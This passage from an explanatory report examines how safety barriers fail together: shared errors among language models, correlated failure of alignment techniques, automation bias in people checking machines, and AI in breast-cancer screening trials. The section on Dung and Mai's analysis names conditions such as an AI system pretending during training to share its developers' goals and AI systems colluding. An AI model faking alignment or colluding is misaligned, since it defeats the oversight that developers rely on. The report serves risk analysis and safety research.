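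The same experiment also gives good evidence for redundancy. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide each case. Single programs failed an average of 387 times per million cases, compared with 131 for groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. All 48 programs had passed the same screening, so a buyer could not simply have picked one of the flawless ones.

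Majority voting protected very well against a fault in one program but only weakly against the same fault in many. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. The 31% of groups that contain at least two of those 18 also fail on these cases, so voting cut the mean number of failures on them only from 157 to 131. The remaining failures averaged 230 per program, mostly because of one very poor program, and voting eliminated nearly all of them.

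Ron and colleagues used one specification and ran each combination of tool, model and language once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and no combination of models beat the best single model.

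Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Despite this apparent diversity, most had the same flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and did not account for how the values in it were arranged. A different set of test cases might have made these programs fail together.

### Shared errors across language models

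Many AI barriers give a judgement instead of writing a program. For such judgements, researchers have measured how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters whenever any wrong answer lets a hazard through. They have also measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, which matters if people rely on disagreement between models to reveal mistakes.

Different models often give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed the same legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right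 on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same items. For k judges with average correlation r, the effective number of votes is

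k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, though the small count makes the exact percentage uncertain. A statistical model fitted to the overlap in errors between each pair predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the 67 answers can be right on those 17 problems.

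People share errors too, but apparently less than models do. Kohli applied the same calculation to human annotators and found between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, and a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found that the errors of models from three suppliers had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

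*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the chosen baseline and on the models and questions in the sample. Hard questions, for example, cause even unrelated models to fail together. Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, and most of the panel's shortfall remained. But some questions may be hard for models and easy for people, so the remaining shortfall does not prove that shared data or suppliers are responsible.

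It might seem natural to pair models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this in November 2026 with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p and q, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

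This restates the covariance formula from the previous section. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to extract a verdict from the models' internal activity. They found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another type of classifier, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

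The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. If an equally accurate model from another family replaces one of them and the correlation drops to 0.26, this falls to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, so most of the benefit is lost.

The evidence that shared errors grow with capability is less settled. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models, after correction for chance. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came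 from different companies.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite when models wrote programs. The stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, apparently because the weaker models repeated simple mistakes that the stronger ones avoided. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly. The tasks differ, since a multiple-choice question, unlike a programming problem, gives every model the same tempting wrong answers. The data from Goel and Kim also predate the strongest current models.

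Better models may fail together less often even if the correlation between their errors rises with capability. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong 15.3% of the time. If each is wrong only 10% of the time but the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong 6.4% of the time. The more accurate pair is safer, but its second model catches only 36% of the first one's errors, compared with 49% in the less accurate pair.

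The second check on a language model can be a fixed rule layer instead of another language model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (October 2026) found that several language-model checks added much less protection than their number suggests, while a fixed rule layer and one model check were close to independent.

### Techniques for making AI safe

Developers also layer protections inside the AI itself, because no single alignment technique (a method for keeping AI systems from causing harm) is reliable enough alone. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai tentatively conclude that the seven techniques they compared fail under many of the same conditions, so the risk of catastrophe may be much higher than it seems.

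Dung and Mai's seven conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a system that pretends during training to share its developers' goals, and tasks for which checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Three of the seven techniques are relatively cheap: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. They judge that five of the seven conditions threaten all three. They attribute this mainly to the process these techniques share, in which developers first train a model on large amounts of data and then adjust its behaviour. A sixth condition, collusion between AI systems, threatens the two techniques that use a second AI.

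Other combinations, such as debate and representation engineering, look better. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who may discover from the exchange that one is deceptive. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly defeats both is a system that behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations. This condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have little incentive to use it.

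The authors base their argument on the literature and their own reasoning, not on measurements of techniques failing together. They call the analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are unsettled. For example, in their table they mark deception and collusion as no threat to a technique in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, but in the text they write that these might threaten it.

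Dung and Mai count a condition as shared if each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so one technique may still work when another fails. They do not estimate how likely each condition is, so the number of conditions that two techniques share cannot be converted into a probability that both fail. They also leave out monitoring and other controls outside training, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they compare.

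## People who check machines

Outside the training process, the most familiar control on an AI system is a person who checks its output. People and AI tend to make different mistakes, so they should work well together as barriers. But people, unlike valves, know that there is another barrier, which can change how carefully they check. A person's miss rate measured before the AI was introduced may therefore no longer be accurate.

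### Why people and AI should miss less together

The developers of a laboratory-safety test judged current AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objected that a laboratory would use such a model alongside a researcher, so what matters is the share of hazards that both miss. If the researcher spots 80% of hazards and the model 70%, and their failures are independent, that share is

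0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

A researcher who spots 80% of hazards misses 20%. Adding a model that spots 70% cuts the misses to 6%, provided the researcher and the model miss hazards independently. A weaker model that spots 60% would cut them to 8%. The gain is largest for a tired researcher on a night shift who spots only half the hazards, because the first model cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

Radpour expects nearly independent errors because a language model does not tire, get tunnel vision or grow used to a danger after months of routine. That is a good reason to expect different errors, but some hazards, such as a build-up of static electricity, may be hard for both people and models to spot. The figures of 80% and 70% alone are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 20%.

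The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on the model's warnings and still checks as carefully as before. Of 100 hazards, the researcher alone would miss 20, and the model flags 14 of those. If the researcher dismisses half of these warnings, 13 hazards get through instead of six. Over-reliance can do more damage. The model leaves 30 hazards unflagged, and a careful researcher would miss six of them. A researcher who takes the lack of a warning to mean there is no hazard, and so misses 20 of the 30, is no safer than one who works without the model.

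Radpour accepts that uncritical deference to the AI is the most dangerous case, because it makes human and AI errors correlated, but expects these errors to stay largely uncorrelated while the AI only advises or audits. This is the weakest step in the argument, because much of the evidence for deference comes from systems that only advise.

People and AI catch different errors in practice. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with several AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Once, the person noticed that the measurements had shifted from one structure in the sample towards another, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in how they collected data. However, the person detected only 12% of the errors made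 by one group of agents in each of the first two experiments, and 26% in the third.

### Looking independently or looking second

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) sets out two models of a person working with a machine. The intended machine was software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays, but the models fit many kinds of advisory system.

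In the parallel model, the person examines the case alone, then looks at what the machine has marked and reviews the decision. A danger sign receives attention if either of them notices it, but the person must still judge it correctly. Let M be the probability that the machine misses the sign, H the probability that the person fails to notice it, and C the probability that the person misjudges a sign that one of them has noticed. If these failures are independent,

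P(failure) = M × H + C × (1 − M × H)

If M is 0.1, H is 0.2 and C is 0.1, the pair fails on 11.8% of cases, while the person alone would fail on 28%. Most of the remaining failures are misjudgements, which the machine does nothing to prevent. If some signs are hard for both to notice, the probability that both miss a sign is M × H plus the covariance from the earlier formula for two barriers.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that people work this way. Noticing and judging may not be separate steps, and people may judge a feature differently if the machine pointed it out. Also, nothing stops a hurried user from looking at the machine's output first.

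Their sequential model therefore assumes that the person sees the case and the machine's output together, and it allows the output to influence the person in any way at all. The person makes the final decision, so the system fails whenever the person does:

P(person fails) = P(machine succeeds) × P(person fails when machine succeeds) + P(machine fails) × P(person fails when machine fails)

In an invented example, a machine misses 10% of dangerous cases. The person errs on 10% of the cases it flags and on 50% of those it misses. The total is

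0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

Now suppose that an upgrade halves the machine's misses to 5%. If the person behaves as before, the total falls to 12%. But if people come to trust the better machine so much that they overlook 95% of what it misses, the total is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1425

The machine is twice as good, yet the number of dangerous cases that get through has risen slightly. The person's coverage, the share of the machine's misses that the person catches, has dropped from 50% to 5%. The upgrade reduces the number of dangerous cases that get through only if people overlook less than 90% of the machine's remaining misses.

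The model also shows where a better machine would help most. Strigini and colleagues used the following invented but realistic figures:

| Cases | Share of all cases | Machine misses | Person fails when machine succeeds | Person fails when machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

The person fails on 18.9% of all cases. Cutting the machine's misses on easy cases by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%, because the person does almost as well on those cases without its prompt. The same improvement on difficult cases, which are much rarer, lowers it to 17.1%. Even a perfect machine would leave the failures in the fourth column, unless the people using it also became better at judging what it showed them.

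A large gap between the last two columns can arise even if the machine influences no one, because some cases may be harder than others for both the person and the machine. To find out whether the machine changes how people look, an experimenter has to compare their performance on the same cases with and without it.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared students working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students "flew" a simple simulator, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had the aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. Of the 100 events over eight trials, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

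Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. A person who misses a problem because the machine did not report it makes an error of omission, and a person who follows the machine's wrong advice makes an error of commission.

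Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68. The averages imply that they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop improving overall scores once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important. If the events that an aid tends to miss are also the ones that cause accidents, it may do harm at a much lower failure rate.

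The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated only 81% on average, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain the result. However, students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots show some of the same weaknesses. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots from highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. The researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. It is uncertain whether feeling accountable made them more careful, since careful pilots may also be the ones who feel accountable. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

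### Complacency and inattentive looking

Automation bias concerns how people respond to a machine's output, or to the absence of one. Complacency is a related problem in long monitoring, where the operator watches an apparently reliable machine too little and so notices its malfunctions less often than when controlling the process by hand. One explanation is learned carelessness, in which the operator comes to see checking as unnecessary because checks keep finding nothing wrong.

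The operator may continue the outward steps of checking while paying less attention. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The experimenters had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then to leave five defects unmarked.

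Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent similar amounts of time, uncovered similar areas of the boards, and both reported high effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without fully taking them in. Recording only the time spent on each board would not have revealed the problem.

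Working with the robot made people a weaker second barrier, raising the share of these defects they missed from 15% to 34%. But the robot had marked 91 of the session's 96 defects, so if the students left its correct marks in place, fewer than 2% of all defects got past both. People working alone missed about 20%.

It is less certain that people become worse at catching failures as a machine improves. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They detected failures about equally well at all three levels of reliability. They overlooked about two and a half times as many of the machine's misses as of its false alarms, and did worse when they were busy. However, each person watched displays of all three kinds and divided attention fairly evenly among them,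 so the experiment does not show what happens when an entire control room becomes more reliable.

Strigini and colleagues add that users can adapt only to changes they notice. If dangerous cases are rare and the machine seldom misses them, a user may never learn that its miss rate has halved and so carry on as before. The 95% in the invented example is best read as a warning of what could happen. Students in the circuit-board experiment still caught two-thirds of the robot's misses after a long run of perfect marks. Over months or years, loss of skill could lower that share further.

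### Whether two people do better than one

Skitka tested whether a second person helps catch a machine's errors by comparing 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone on the same kind of simulator. The second person made no significant difference. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the study did not test two people giving the screen their full attention.

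In a later experiment, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical control room. One of their three tasks was to verify an automatic system by opening its raw data, and half of them believed they shared this task with a partner. Out of 144 opportunities, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, while those who believed they had a partner checked 85. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing.

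On average, at least one member of each pair checked 125 of the 144, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If both partners had checked as often as the people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from working in pairs. It also gives some evidence that complacency is not inevitable, because people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, even though the automation never failed.

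Individual feedback can restore the benefit of a second person. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared a monitoring task and expected to be told only their team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Together, they did no better than one person. But those who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

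Two people can also do well without feedback. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find rare target letters in 320 noisy images, a task designed to resemble X-ray screening. In the first experiment, paired inspectors knew that someone else would search the same images but could not see the other person's marks. They worked as hard as people inspecting alone. Single inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent single inspectors.

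Individually, the paired inspectors found 50% and 46% of the targets, slightly more than the single inspectors did. If the partners' failures had been independent, they would have found about 73% together. The actual result was close to this, so it does not show that the partners covered each other's weaknesses.

In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspector saw marks supposedly left by the first. The marks were correct until the last quarter, when they disappeared, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but they found about as many of the nine as people working alone (3.05, compared with 3.21). In an earlier study, Cymek and Manzey found a large drop in effort when the second checker saw a reliable partner's results. Participants in that study also had two other tasks, so workload may explain the difference.

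Pairs did well in the blinded inspection but gained little in the control room, although partners could not see each other's results in either case. One possible reason is that inspectors with difficult images could expect to find something, whereas the control-room system almost never seemed to need checking. Pairs in the blinded inspection also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for single inspectors.

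There is little evidence from workplaces. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine quantitative studies from high-risk industries outside health care. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, reports in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* that staff shortages and interruptions make double checks inconsistent in hospitals. It adds that many staff see the main purpose of a double check as sharing responsibility, which may encourage each person to rely on the other to check carefully.

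### Checking current AI

Experiments with newer AI show the same tendencies, to widely varying degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

Training or selection may affect how often people accept a wrong recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification themselves and then saw an AI's recommendation. Members of the general public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so 3.9% of the time. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show how well either group would notice something the AI had left out.

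*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely but wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used language models showed significant automation bias. Fluent, confident text plausibly makes this bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

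Physicians can also underuse a good machine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised trial of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though it performed well alone. In terms of the sequential model, the physicians still failed on many cases where the machine would have succeeded.

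*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. However, similar notes do not show how often physicians would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

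A test of human checking has to include both correct and incorrect output, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error but make the machine useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues for scoring people on both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone. The same paper cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong.

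Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer much easier than solving the problem alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces it. General reminders seem weaker. In Skitka's crew experiment, neither an instruction to verify every directive nor the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced errors. Teaching participants about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many of the events the aid failed to announce.

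## Breast screening as a measured case

Most experiments on how people check machines use students or simulators. In breast screening, trained professionals judge real mammograms (breast X-rays), and later events show who was right. In many European programmes, two specialists, called readers, examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a further review, called arbitration, settles the decision. A demand here is a mammogram from a woman who has cancer, and the barriers fail jointly if she gets an all-clear.

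Programmes record each judgement separately, so researchers can count the cancers that the first reader missed, the second caught or arbitration dismissed. Later diagnoses reveal most of the cancers that everyone missed. Cancers diagnosed between an all-clear and the next screening are called interval cancers, and their rate is the closest measure a programme has of joint failure. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that the second reader detects an additional 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women.

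These later diagnoses are an imperfect standard for judging readers, because some interval cancers were invisible at screening or had not yet developed. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Counting all the others as reader errors makes every reader look less accurate. It also makes any two readers look more dependent than they are, since both will always miss a cancer that nobody could see.

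### The older computer aids

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms is older than today's AI. US regulators approved one such product, ImageChecker, in 1998. In a later British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers found or how many false alarms they raised.

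Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, examined what lay behind that average. Even readers who had not seen the machine's output missed 57% of the cancers the machine missed, but only 14% of those it marked correctly. Neither had influenced the other, so the overlap came from some cancers being hard for both. The machine missed 25% of the cancers and the readers 24.7%. If their failures had been independent, about 6% of all the cancers would have been missed by both, but the actual share was 14%.

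The machine could still have cut readers' miss rate from 24.7% to 14.3% if they had acted on every correct mark and otherwise read as before. Their actual miss rate with the marks was 24.2%. One reason was that the machine also marked many harmless spots, and readers dismissed some correct marks along with the false ones.

Readers also drew conclusions from the absence of marks, although the software was meant only to point out things they might overlook. On normal mammograms that the software left unmarked, false alarms fell from 15.5% to 9.7% when readers could see its output. If a woman has cancer and the software marks nothing, the same reassurance can lead readers to miss it.

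An experiment with unusually many machine errors exposed this danger. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that 20 readers judged 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, with the machine's output available. The machine had missed 20 of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without the machine.

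| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the machine's output | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 21% | 46% |
| All | 52% | 68% |

When the machine failed to mark a cancer, readers using it recalled that cancer less than half as often as readers without the machine. But the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the machine also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where its output should have helped, so part of the difference may come from the readers themselves. The gap on marked cancers was not statistically significant, and the gap on unmarked cancers was nearly three times as wide. This wider gap remained after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible.

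Ten of the readers who had used the machine returned a questionnaire. Four of them thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, so they probably did not compensate for the actual rise from about a quarter to two-thirds.

It is less clear whether the readers looked less carefully at unmarked mammograms or noticed a doubtful spot and took the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence in these studies that readers looked less carefully, but researchers who watched readers at work saw some use a missing mark as an argument against recall.

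The effect also seems to depend on the reader. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the British trial and scored each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled. With the machine, the 44 lower-scoring readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six highest-scoring readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. The machine had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

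The loss among the best readers was about 13 decisions, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also selected these six readers by their results without the machine, so some decline on a second reading could be due to chance. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because a reader's score was only weakly related to the share of cancers found. Still, the analysis shows how an average effect of zero can hide help for some readers and harm for others. A clinic with a different mix of readers and cancers could see a net benefit or a net harm.

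### One AI system with several jobs

The best evidence on newer systems comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, an AI system that scores the risk of cancer on each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read each of the others. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious spots after first looking at the mammogram without them.

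*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. In the table, sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were not recalled. The reading and detection counts come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

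| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening protected women at least about as well with 44% fewer readings. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a decrease.

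Sensitivity was higher in the AI group mainly because screening found 76 more cancers, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the cancers not yet found in the second group may come to light later, and some might never cause harm. The comparison of sensitivities is therefore less informative about joint failures than the interval cancer rate.

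The arrangement made several defences depend on one score. If Transpara gave a cancer a score of 3, only one radiologist read the mammogram, with no marks available and knowing that the software had rated the case low-risk. The equivalent on a petrol tank would be sending a field operator to check the level only when the gauge already showed a problem.

Lång and colleagues introduced this influence deliberately, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group came from the 2,875 mammograms that scored 10, and only six came from the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7. These figures include only cancers that radiologists found, so they would omit a cancer that the software scored low and the only radiologist missed.

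Radiologists had instructions to recall women whose software scores were in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were not simply following the software. Hernström and colleagues see this as a reason to leave the final decision to people.

MASAI compared two complete arrangements, so it can show which protected women better overall, but not how strongly the barriers in the AI group depended on each other. Nor can it separate the effects of the scores and the marks. To measure the scores' influence, researchers would need to know how often radiologists miss low-scoring cancers when they cannot see the score. The mammograms from the double-reading group could help show this, but the researchers did not run the software on them during the trial. They planned to store the trial's images for later analysis, so the comparison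 may still be possible.

Overall totals can also hide a weakness in detecting one type of cancer. Screening with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be faint on mammograms, compared with 40 in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the overall increase in detection.

The trial also cannot show how the influence will develop over years of use. The AI group had 20% more detected cancers than the control group in the analysis of the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the software and perhaps trusted it more. Lång and colleagues had warned that growing trust could turn into over-reliance.

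Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's judgement separate for longer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI increased the number of cancers found by 4%, compared with 29% in MASAI. The studies also used different software, so this doesn't prove that letting the AI influence radiologists works better than keeping it separate. The review averaged the results of these two studies and a Korean one, but advised against using the average because the studies addressed different questions.

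### How arbitration can cancel the AI's contribution

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) followed an AI system's findings through arbitration. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres to compare the original two human readers with the first reader paired with an AI system from Google. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader had flagged. For the study, 22 professionals worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases again under each centre's rules.

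The table shows the share of women flagged by at least one member of each pair, and the share still recalled after arbitration.

| Women | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
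| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The human pair scores 100% in the first row because these are the cancers that the original readers had found. The next two rows show what the AI added. They cover the 371 cancers that the original screening had missed. The pair with the AI flagged 124 of them, and the human pair flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the lead of the pair with the AI fell from 73 cancers to 10.

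Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms. Without it, the pair with the AI would have recalled nearly one in eight women who had no cancer. Arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms and wrongly overruled 93 of its correct flags, so they dismissed about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. The final result was about as good as with two human readers, but not clearly better.

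Some of the AI's apparent lead was unusable because the AI could flag the right woman but mark the wrong place. Of the 84 wrongly overruled cases in which experts had recorded the cancer's location, the AI had missed the location entirely in 36. An arbitrator who dismissed a harmless spot in such a case judged that spot correctly, even though the woman had cancer. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer but also other places, which may have distracted the arbitrators.

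Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the AI lacked, for 75% of the wrongly overruled cases and about half of all arbitrated cases involving the AI. A spot that has not changed for three years usually looks harmless. Comparing the images probably helped arbitrators reject many false alarms, but it may also have led them to reject some slow-growing cancers.

A further reason is the order of the barriers. If the AI flags a cancer that the first reader missed, the cancer is probably hard for people to see, so the human arbitrators are likely to miss it too. The AI therefore adds little if people with the same weakness must confirm each of its findings. The arbitrators' task was harder still because 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

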